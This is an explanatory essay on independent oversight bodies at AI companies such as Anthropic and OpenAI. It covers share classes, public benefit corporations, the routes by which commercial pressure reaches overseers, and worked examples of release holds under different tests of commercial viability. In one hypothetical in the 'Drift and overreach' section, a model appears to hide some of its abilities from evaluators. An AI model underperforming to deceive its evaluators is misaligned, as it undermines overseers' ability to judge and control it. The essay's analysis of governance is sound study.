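# Independent oversight bodies in AI companies and the limits set by commercial viability

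## What is an independent oversight body, and why does the company's survival matter to its design?

An independent oversight body is a group with a formal role in checking a company's decisions on safety or mission, whose members can decide against the company's commercial interest without losing their positions, pay, funding or access to information. It may be part of the company's board of directors or separate from it. Two of the best-known AI companies have a body of roughly this kind. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation oversees the business.

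The members of an independent oversight body do not share in the company's profits, which is the reason for having them. They still depend on the business, because a company that cannot pay for its computers and staff stops operating, which ends its work on its mission and leaves the body with nothing to oversee. Commercial viability means the company's ability to keep operating, and people's standards for it range from paying debts on time to keeping up with rivals. The designers have to give the body enough power to refuse something profitable while keeping the company in business.

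### Who ordinarily controls a company

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Directors and executives have fiduciary duties to take care over their decisions and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Shareholders try to enforce those duties with votes and lawsuits, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The lawsuits often fail because, under the "business judgment rule", courts defer to decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. An ordinary board therefore has a fair amount of legal room to be cautious, but much less practical room, because shareholders can replace it.

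Investors in young companies usually have more control than that. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which come with privileges such as earlier payment and a veto over some major decisions. Through the board, they influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. If the company then fails to grow as planned and has to raise money on worse terms, the new investors may install their own board. When a company runs short of cash, everyone else can therefore lose control, including anyone responsible for protecting the mission.

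Founders can rearrange all this by creating share classes, types of share with their own voting and economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out five:

- Class A carries one vote per share, and is the class that the public can buy.
- Class N has the same economic rights and, with narrow exceptions, no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners.
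- Class T belongs to the trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors and has no claim on profit.
- Class F is a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, again with no claim on profit.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, who can vote it only on a few matters. It has no economic rights either.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the resemblance between Anthropic's share structure and the special shares, common at technology companies, that keep founders in charge. Anthropic's Class T shares, by contrast, let trustees whom the company describes as financially disinterested choose most of its directors.

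### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are also both public benefit corporations, an unusual legal form for a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

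In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to illustrate how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, he argued, rejecting his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

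They could have, but it is hard to see who would have forced them to. The Delaware Code makes the balancing duty easy to meet. A director's decision need only be informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors also owe no duty under these provisions to the people affected or to anyone who stands to gain from the public benefit. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require more.

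That leaves the shareholders, and not all of them. To sue over the balancing duty, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company has shares on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. (An ordinary Delaware corporation sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, one that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, as Open Casebook points out.)

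For companies of this size, the two thresholds are very far apart. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so 2% of it would have cost around $19 billion. Since Anthropic's listing in November, about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million at the offering price of $83, are enough. At OpenAI, which was still raising money privately that month at a reported $1.25 trillion, a 2% stake would be about $25 billion. Listing made the duty much easier to enforce, at least on paper. Plaintiffs must still meet the other conditions for such suits and then get past that low bar, and most people who buy shares don't want to sue a company for putting profit first.

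There is also little history to go on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds very little public litigation of this kind, and reports that some scholars think the form nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects directors who take outsiders into account. The listed companies that ABC News gives as examples, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company. Anthropic did not think the form sufficient. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors balance public and private interests but does not make them accountable to anyone other than stockholders. It created the trust to fill that gap.

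### Four kinds of oversight body

The independent oversight bodies that companies have set up or could set up, including trusts, fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of body | What it can do | Who can remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory council | Give advice, which management may ignore | The company, whenever it likes |
| Outside board with binding decisions | Settle a defined set of questions on which the company has promised to obey | Whoever controls its founding documents and its budget, which may be the company itself |
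| Trust that elects directors | Choose and dismiss some or most of the directors, through a special share class | Depends on the trust agreement; shareholders may or may not have a way in |
| Nonprofit parent | Control the business from above, usually by choosing its board | No shareholders exist to do it; its own directors usually choose their successors, and a state attorney general can take them to court |

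The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one and is usually harder to fill in. Anthropic's trustees elect one another, so the trust is self-perpetuating. Before the listing, loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. loops presumed that any such provision was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

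People who have no formal power to remove directors can also force them out. When the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost nobody had the formal power to remove them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of those directors were gone.

### Why AI makes the problem harder

Many companies could harm outsiders, but few are overseen by a trust or a nonprofit parent. Two features of frontier AI, the building of models at or near the limit of what anyone can make, explain why independent oversight has become a pressing question there. One is that most of the people who would be harmed own no shares in the company responsible. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* lists risks ranging from biased systems and lost privacy to help for terrorists and, at the extreme, machines that people cannot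 control.

Economists call a cost that a business imposes on outsiders an externality, and the usual remedy is regulation. The chapter draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for two reasons why regulation may fall short: governments cannot write rules for every harm, and some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to clean up. For example, leaving coal in the ground costs less than cleaning the air after burning it. Similarly, holding back a dangerous model is easier than undoing what people have done with it. The company is best placed to decide to hold the model back, but it also loses money by doing so.

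The other feature is the company's need for outside investment. OpenAI started as a nonprofit living on donations and created for-profit subsidiaries because donations would not pay for the research. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the investment group SoftBank. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) added a further $11 billion in November. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its planned spending on compute, the processing power used to train and run models, rose from about $600 billion in a February target to $856 billion in a July presentation to investors,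 according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic raised its latest round on the stock market. The initial $81.3 billion was a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After the underwriting banks took up their option on extra shares, the total reached about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company and the rest for selling shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sold another $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of these investors also supply Anthropic's computing power.

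Anthropic's current finances look healthy, but its future commitments are a worry. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that about $3.45 billion of cash was left after running costs and capital spending. Tully also counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. That total is more than thirteen times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, instead counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or up to $750 billion with chip leases included.

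Anthropic's customers have not made commitments on that scale. Around 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in the filing that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

The strongest action an oversight body could take is a release hold, a decision to delay or stop the release of a model. During a hold, customers can switch to a rival's newer model, while the company's compute bill stays the same. For Anthropic, a hold of a few months would probably hurt growth and the share price long before it threatened the company's survival, because Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing and its older models would keep earning money. An important question is how much of that harm should count as a threat to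 viability.

### Drift and overreach

An oversight body in this position can fail in two opposite ways. One is drift, in which the body gradually gives way to commercial pressure. The term comes from Hart and Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to make it more profitable by running it less responsibly. Each shareholder has too small a vote to change the outcome by refusing, so even those with a conscience sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and run the company less responsibly before any bidder appears.

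An oversight body can give in to commercial pressure even when nobody is trying to buy the company. Suppose a company has a five-member safety committee that can hold any release. In its first year, the committee holds a model for eight weeks while testers check whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Meanwhile, a rival launches and wins a large customer. For the next model, the chief executive asks whether four weeks would be enough, and has decent reasons. The year after that, the tests run after launch, and the company promises to withdraw the model if they find a problem. By the fourth year, the committee has approved six releases in a row. Nobody has threatened or outvoted its members, and it would be hard to identify the meeting at which they gave in.

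Overreach occurs when an insulated body uses its power in a way that harms the company, the mission or both. Suppose a second invented company answers to trustees whom nobody can remove. An ambiguous test result suggests that a new model hides some of its abilities from evaluators. The trustees order a hold and set no condition for lifting it. The company has ten months of cash, and compute contracts that it must pay whether or not it uses the machines. Large customers leave in the fifth month, and lenders decline to help in the seventh. In the tenth, the company sells its models and its research team to a competitor that has no oversight body and releases the model a few weeks later. The trustees may have been right about the test, but they lost the company and did not prevent the model's release.

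An investor override lets shareholders remove the oversight body or take away its powers, usually by a very large majority. It might have saved the second company by ending the trustees' control while the company still had cash. At the first company, it could easily have made things worse, because the committee would have had one more reason to settle for four weeks.

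## How does commercial pressure reach an oversight body, and what can block it?

The imagined safety committee gave up its eight weeks of checks without losing a vote or a member. Commercial pressure can reach a body like that by at least eight routes. Four act on the members, through their appointments, their pay, the body's budget and the information they receive. The others act on the company, because investors, suppliers of computing power, employees and founders can all do serious damage by withdrawing. Lawyers can write fairly good protections for the members, but they can do much less about pressure from people the company needs.

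### Appointment and removal

The most direct way to control an oversight body is to appoint compliant members and dismiss stubborn ones. A self-perpetuating body chooses its own members, so outsiders can't appoint compliant ones. Fixed terms guarantee members their seats for a set period, and staggered terms end at different times, so nobody can replace the whole body at once. If members can be removed only for cause, whoever wants to dismiss one must show misconduct or neglect, not just disagreement with the member's decisions.

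In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) points to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which combines several of these protections. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president therefore fills only two seats in a four-year term, unless other governors leave early.

The right length for a term is less obvious than that example suggests. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), Anthropic's trustees served one-year terms. The chapter cites studies finding that foundation-owned companies tend to do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", and suggests that a year is probably too short to come to feel that way. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss 2026) instead lists short terms as one way to keep overseers loyal to the public. Short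 terms do have advantages at Anthropic, where the trustees elect one another. A trustee who wants another year must please the other trustees rather than the company, and they can quickly replace someone who turns out badly. But a body with high turnover knows less about the company than the executives it is supposed to check.

A rule that members can be removed only for cause protects them only if someone other than the person removing them can decide what counts as cause. President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before her appointment, and his administration did not let her answer them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the majority thought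 accepting the government's position would in effect let presidents dismiss governors at will. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, objected that the law mentions neither notice nor a hearing. A company can avoid that argument by writing down what counts as cause, who decides, and how a member of its oversight body may reply.

None of these rules ensures that empty seats are filled, so a body can shrink without anyone being dismissed. When the Harvard chapter appeared, two of Anthropic's first five trustees had stepped down and the trust had not replaced them.

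### Pay, shareholdings and the body's budget

Members who own shares in the company make money when it releases successful products and lose money when they block a release. The usual protection is to ban members from having a financial interest in the company and to give them pay that doesn't depend on its results. This ban is worth having, but members can profit in other ways. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Sam Altman held interests, including the fusion startup Helion and the online forum Reddit. A member with no shares in the company could similarly own part of a supplier, or hope for a later job in the industry. A thorough ban has to cover these too, and has to last for some time after the member leaves.

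OpenAI once tried a looser version of the same idea on its investors and employees. It capped their profits, at up to a hundred times the investment for some investors, partly so that they would care less about maximizing profit. Weiss doubts that caps do much. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money going into generative AI startups in the first nine and a half months of 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A cap on returns has little effect on investors who put strategic aims first. It may even backfire with others, because people who gain little from the company's long-term growth have less reason to accept a loss today for the sake of safety.

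A company can also put pressure on an oversight body by cutting its budget. Irrevocable funding prevents this. The company gives the money away permanently, usually to a separate trust, as Meta did for the Oversight Board that rules on its disputed posts. The Federal Reserve funds itself with interest from the government securities it owns, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget. Caputo suggests that AI companies set aside a fund for their safety teams that doesn't depend on the company's growth, so that people can oppose the chief executive without fearing for their livelihoods.

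Irrevocable funding protects the body only until the money runs out. Members with a five-year fund will probably start thinking about its renewal well before the fifth year. The protection is also weaker if the company gives shares instead of cash, because the body's budget then rises and falls with the share price. The ban on shareholdings was meant to end that dependence.

### Information and staff

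An oversight body can act only on what it knows, and most of that comes from the company. At OpenAI in October 2024, according to Caputo, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. That group decided whether to send a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The board had the formal power to overrule the leaders.

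The chief executive appointed the advisory group's members, and the board was only consulted. Membership rotated every year, and the company's framework did not protect members from removal. If the team reported a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

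Caputo's remedy is independent staff. The board would approve appointments to the safety teams, the teams would report directly to the board, and the company could not freely dismiss their members. An oversight body without such staff needs at least the right to see test results before executives summarize them. A general right to information is rather weak, because its members must know a document exists before they can ask for it.

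Weiss thinks that even well-informed outsiders will often judge worse than founders. Overseers without shares impose fewer "conflict costs", the harm that comes from putting profit first, but they may impose more "competence costs", the harm that comes from honest mistakes. Weiss compares an AI system that picks targets for nuclear missiles with one that makes music playlists. Anyone can see why losing control of the missiles would be a disaster, but only someone with deep technical knowledge can say how likely it is. The playlist program is easy to understand, but it is hard to tell whether it narrows people's tastes or harms cultural diversity. Outside overseers are weakest with systems like the missile controller.

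Overseers can ask the founders for advice, but they have to decide whether to believe it. Founders have an obvious interest in saying that a product is safe, so suspicious overseers may block it even when the founders are right. Overseers have no such reason to doubt a founder who warns that a product is dangerous. Weiss takes the founders' advantage in knowledge from research on young startups, where only a few people understand the technology. At a company with thousands of employees, the chief executive also learns about most test results from someone else, so much of the knowledge gap between executives and overseers depends on whom the testers report to.

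Requiring an oversight body to publish its reasons is meant to stop it from yielding to commercial pressure unnoticed. If the safety committee had been required to publish an explanation each time it shortened its checks, outsiders could have compared the eight-week decision with the four-week one and asked what had changed. But an honest explanation may describe a security flaw or a method of misuse. That gives the company good grounds for cutting the details, and a reader can't easily distinguish a careful summary from an evasive one. A partial solution would be to publish the length of each hold and the votes, and show the rest to a regulator.

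### Investors and suppliers of computing power

Venture capital investors usually release their money in rounds, so a company depends more on the next round as it spends its cash. It can look for other investors, but they tend to take an existing investor's refusal to continue funding as a bad sign. Weiss points out that an investor could use this position to demand that a company release a product early, and that even an oversight body with full legal control might agree.

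In the argument's numerical example, a startup with no cash is about to release its first product. A safety feature would add 10 units to the product's value to society but make it somewhat less profitable. The investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. The overseers care only about society, and closing the company is worth zero.

| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | Overseers' choice without the threat | Their choice under the threat | Loss to society |
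| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release; the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the overseers give in because they care about the public, and a less safe product is still worth more to society than no product. Fixed terms and a ban on shareholdings would make no difference in this case. Weiss concludes that only overseers determined to minimize risk above all else could hold out every time, and that they would also do harm by blocking useful products.

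The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat, even though this would destroy the investor's own stake. Overseers can refuse if they doubt that assumption or if their company has cash reserves. Reserves therefore protect the body's independence as well as the business. Anthropic's large reserves would make it hard to threaten, whereas OpenAI still depends on new investment.

Suppliers of computing power have similar leverage over AI companies, and some are also investors. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is thought to have been credits for its cloud computing service. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would paralyze OpenAI's work. Microsoft also has its own shareholders to consider, and its share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke.

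A company can reduce the risk of losing its computers by using several suppliers, under contracts that none of them can end because of a dispute over safety. Both companies have moved in that direction. But a supplier that promises capacity for years usually wants guaranteed payment in return, so the company must keep paying a large fixed bill throughout a release hold.

### Employees who hold shares, and founders nobody can replace

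Hart and Zingales had in mind listed companies with many small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have a different problem because they protected their boards against shareholders and then gave shares to employees and suppliers, who are much more powerful. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

An oversight body that is well protected from shareholders may still have to give way to the company's staff. Startups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they offer scarce engineers and suppliers a share of future profits. Employees on a plain salary generally want a stable employer, but those with a large shareholding stand to gain a fortune if a risky strategy works, so they may accept more risk. Employees can also cripple the company by leaving together, which ordinary shareholders cannot do.

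Employees' shares can be worth very large sums. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the November 2023 crisis, when nearly all of them threatened to leave, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering writing their own holdings down to zero.

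The chapter considers two ways of changing what the superstakeholders want. One is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety targets over, say, three years, and fewer if it has accidents. This would work best for problems that show up soon, such as biased outputs, because a researcher whose work might contribute to a disaster in twenty years will have collected the shares long before. Whoever measures safety would also control employees' pay, so the chapter suggests giving the job to an external referee like Anthropic's trust. The trustees would gain a useful power, but every employee would have a reason to lobby them.

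The other way is to borrow money and pay people in cash. Scholars have designed bonds that the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Under either design, drifting from the mission would cost shareholders money. But according to the chapter, few investors would provide such financing in the amounts that AI companies need.

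A founder can have as much power as the whole staff just by threatening to leave. Investors often back a young company because of its founders, and Weiss notes that if a star founder leaves, they may be left with a company worth little. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in a 2023 article (reviewed by Matteo Gatti in the online law journal Jotwell) that by offering to hire Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft was close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Any company with strict internal rules has this weakness, because a rival without the rules can hire its people.

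Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since made similar deals with the startups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection, hiring employees and paying to license the technology without buying the companies. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can make any one person's departure less damaging by sharing knowledge more widely and preparing successors, but it cannot do much about a founder whom most of the staff would follow.

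### How much of this rests on evidence

The drift argument starts from well-supported premises. AI companies pay people in shares, economists have studied how shareholding affects employees, and OpenAI's staff clearly had the power to defeat a board. But the staff's motives are uncertain. Their letter could have come from a desire to protect their shares, admiration for Altman, or anger at how little the directors explained. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened, and one episode is weak support for its suggestion that drift may be inevitable.

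Employees can push toward caution too. According to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left by October 2024, counting from the old board's departure. Such departures are also a problem for an oversight body, because the people most likely to support it are often the first to leave. The chapter's premise that these companies have little but shares to offer is also out of date. Anthropic had billions of dollars left after its costs in the first half of 2026 and could pay employees more in cash, though it would still be competing with employers who offer shares.

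Tallarita's main argument, as Jotwell summarizes it, is that even a perfectly drafted ban on pursuing profit would fail because investors would put their money into companies with looser rules. He expects more from boards whose directors have varied views and give the job substantial time, and would leave the extreme risks to legal controls like those on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's record stock market listing is evidence against a simple version of the argument about investors, since buyers knew that a trust would elect most of the directors. It doesn't refute the stronger version, because Anthropic never promised to give up profit and its investors reportedly have a way to remove the trustees.

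Weiss argues that only famous founders can impose unusual terms on investors, which would fit both Anthropic's success and Tallarita's worry. Anthropic's early funding rounds were ten to twenty times the industry norm. Among startups in general, unusual corporate forms are rare. Between 2013 and 2019, investors made 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations, while venture capital funds made about 50,000 investments in all. These figures give little evidence of why the form is rare, because few founders may have asked for it.

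Weiss argues mostly from theory because Weiss considers two companies too small a sample. Investors' use of staged funding to influence startups is well documented, but the example of an investor using it to force the release of an unsafe product is hypothetical. Research on startups supports the claim that founders understand their technology better than outside directors do, but nobody has shown that this makes them better judges of AI risk. Commercial pressure can reach oversight bodies by these routes, but much less is known about how often the bodies give way to it.

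### The comparison with independent government agencies

Caputo would give oversight boards inside AI companies the protections described above for the Federal Reserve, because a chief executive might be tempted to rush a model out before a funding round, just as a president might be tempted to overheat the economy before an election. The board learns about dangers from teams that the chief executive controls, so Caputo would also give safety teams protected positions and their own funding. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products, and that outside regulation would still be needed.

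Since then, the Supreme Court has removed much of the legal basis for the agencies' independence. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without cause. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause too. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition".

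The ruling does not stop a company from copying the old model. It rests on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, and no such clause governs a private company. The nearest equivalent is the rule in Delaware law that the board runs the corporation, and companies can modify that rule. Weiss describes a recent amendment that lets a corporation agree, in a contract with shareholders, to get someone else's consent before taking certain actions. Courts have not yet settled the amendment's limits, and directors still can't use it to escape their fiduciary duties.

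Independent agencies also face a democratic objection that applies much less to companies. Voters elect the president, so they have less control over officials the president can't dismiss. Nobody outside a company elects its chief executive. Caputo similarly argues that a president is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's commercial leaders have aims that can conflict with the public's.

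The ruling weakens the analogy as evidence that such protection lasts. The commissioners' protection held for about ninety years, then ended because a higher authority changed its mind. For an oversight body in a company, the higher authority is whoever can amend the charter or the trust agreement. A for-cause clause gives little protection if the founders and investors can delete it by an ordinary vote.

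Some of the agencies' other protections survived. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for a decision. A company could similarly require that at least one overseer from outside management vote for each major release. These rules slow a body down, and a quorum requirement can be used to disable it. The Senate could do this to a commission by refusing to confirm new members, and a company that controls appointments to its oversight body could do it by leaving seats empty.

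### The cost of insulation

Every protection against commercial pressure also protects bad oversight. If the company can dismiss members only for misconduct, it must keep one who is honest but repeatedly wrong. Members who own no shares lose no money if a needless hold ruins the company. A guaranteed budget keeps funding the body even when its work is poor, and staff who depend on the body for their jobs may hesitate to criticize it. Publishing the reasons for a decision can make a mistake harder to reverse, because the members have defended it in public.

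The Court's majority in *Slaughter* had a related concern about officials who exercise the president's power without answering to the president. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, an article published by a campaigning law firm, Caruso (2026) complains that the old rule left such officials with no meaningful check on their power. That is an overstatement, since courts could review their decisions and Congress could change their powers. An oversight body in a company may face fewer checks.

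Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call such overseers "agents without principals" because they act on behalf of society, but society can't instruct or replace them. A company can't easily pay them for success either, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way they measure profit. Fried and Reiter warn that these overseers may do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own mission, as well as too little, which is what most critics expect. They base this warning on OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Two cases can show that the danger exists but not how common it is, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had lasted about two decades before it broke down.

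Insulating overseers from commercial pressure has drawbacks even when the overseers are good. Weiss expects investors to pay less for shares in a company whose sale they can't control, and founders to put in less effort if trustees can replace them on debatable safety grounds. Fried and Reiter add that if only one or two companies have a strong oversight body, their competitors will take whatever business the body refuses.

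A lawsuit is one of the few remaining ways to correct an insulated oversight body, and it may correct only failures that harm the company. Anthropic's trust exists to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so no beneficiaries can sue the trustees. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic itself can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might well sue trustees who damage the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it release something profitable and unsafe.

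## What can "commercial viability" mean as a limit on an oversight body?

Stockholders who sue trustees for damaging a company have to argue that the damage was too great. Anyone who wants to limit an oversight body in advance has to define "too great", and a rule that the body must respect the company's "commercial viability" doesn't do so. Depending on how the phrase is interpreted, a safety committee could be allowed to delay a model's release for a year or forbidden to delay it for even a day.

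### Four tests of viability

The loosest test is solvency, which lawyers judge by whether a company can pay its bills as they fall due and whether its assets exceed its liabilities. At a fast-growing company, the asset test could in principle cause an oversight body to lose its powers because the business was doing well. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes about $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes and similar instruments, which investors can turn into shares. The notes rose in value because Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

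Paying bills on time is a better measure, but it gives little warning. A company that can pay this month's bills may already be unable to pay next year's, and customers and lenders often leave before the money runs out.

A stricter test requires the company to keep a set cash reserve, either a fixed sum or enough for some number of months. That leaves time to raise money or find a buyer on decent terms. The rule has to define what counts as cash, because much of an AI company's funding comes with conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion subject to conditions, and that the chip designer AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached delivery milestones. When Anthropic listed, the two companies paid $12.5 billion of this in cash. A week earlier, the reserve test could have counted all or none of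 that money, depending on how strictly the rule defined cash.

Under a third test, the company must stay close to the technical frontier, mostly for the sake of its mission. A company well behind its rivals may be able to pay its bills for years, but it can't study the most dangerous models directly and has less influence over how others handle them. The drawback is that the pace of the least careful rival then limits how long everyone else can spend on safety checks. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, raised a version of this worry with the Associated Press, asking whether competition from Chinese models that answer almost anything would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to "rethink some of those guardrails".

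The strictest test requires the company to maximize its returns. An oversight body exists to refuse things that are profitable but unsafe, and any such refusal lowers returns. Under this test, the body could block only unprofitable releases, which managers already have good reason to block.

The test would still permit many holds, because long-run returns include the cost of scandals and lawsuits. But it would permit them only where safety is profitable, so the overseers would just be correcting managers' mistakes about profit. They would have no grounds for a hold when the harm falls on people who can't sue or take their business elsewhere.

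The frontier test can become the same as this one. If staying at the frontier takes all the money a company can raise, the company needs every dollar of revenue and every investor's confidence, and any costly refusal endangers its place at the frontier. How similar the two tests are depends on how much money the company can spare.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has $12 billion in cash and loses $1 billion a month. It has a new model ready, and revenue from the model would cut the loss to $0.2 billion a month. The oversight body is considering a release hold of *h* months. The firm would lose $1 billion in each month of the hold and $0.2 billion in each remaining month of the year, so its losses for the year, in billions of dollars, would be:

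*h* + 0.2 × (12 − *h*) = 2.4 + 0.8*h*

Each month of delay therefore costs $0.8 billion. A rival plans to release a similar model in two months.

| Test | Condition | Longest hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvency over the year | 2.4 + 0.8*h* ≤ 12 | 12 months |
| A $6 billion reserve | 2.4 + 0.8*h* ≤ 12 − 6 | 4.5 months |
| No more than one month behind the rival | *h* ≤ 2 + 1 | 3 months |
| Maximum returns | 0.8*h* as small as possible | None |

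The solvency figure is generous because the calculation covers only one year. A firm that held its model for all twelve months would end the year with no cash and still be losing $0.2 billion a month. If it has to stay solvent for two years, it can hold the model for at most nine months.

Which test is stricter depends on how far away the rival is. If the rival were six months away, the frontier test would permit a hold of seven months, and the reserve would become the tighter limit. If the rival were a week away, the frontier test would permit only about five weeks, even though the firm's finances and model had not changed.

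If investors put in another $4 billion, the firm could hold the model for 9.5 months and still keep its reserve. Investors can therefore influence how long the safety checks last by granting or refusing the money, even if they have no vote on the oversight body.

### Three decision rules

A test sets a limit, but the overseers also need a rule for deciding what to do within it. They could weigh safety against profit, put safety first subject to a viability constraint, or put safety first even if the company ends. In the formulas below, *S*(*h*) is the harm prevented by a hold of *h* months, *C*(*h*) is what the hold costs the company, and *k* is the weight the overseers give to each dollar of that cost. *V*(*h*) is the company's financial position after the hold, and *F* is the floor, the lowest position the rule allows.

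| Decision rule | Choose the *h* that gives | Hold in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weigh safety against profit | the largest *S*(*h*) − *k* × *C*(*h*) | 3 months |
| Safety first, subject to a viability constraint | the largest *S*(*h*), provided that *V*(*h*) ≥ *F* | 4.5 months |
| Safety first, even if the company ends | the largest *S*(*h*) | Until the cash runs out |

The holds in the last column are calculated on the assumption that the first month of checks would prevent an expected $4 billion of harm to outsiders, and each later month half as much as the one before. A dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar of profit (*k* = 1). Overseers who weigh harm against profit stop after three months, because the fourth would prevent $0.5 billion of harm and cost $0.8 billion. Overseers bound by the $6 billion reserve stop after 4.5 months. Overseers who consider only the harm from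 this model never stop, even though the thirteenth month would prevent just about $1 million of harm and would put the company out of business.

How the three rules rank in caution depends on the stakes. If the first month of checks would prevent $40 billion of harm, and each later month half as much as the month before, overseers who weigh harm against profit would hold the model for six months. The reserve would still limit them to 4.5 months. A viability constraint protects small safety gains from commercial objections, but it also blocks some very large gains.

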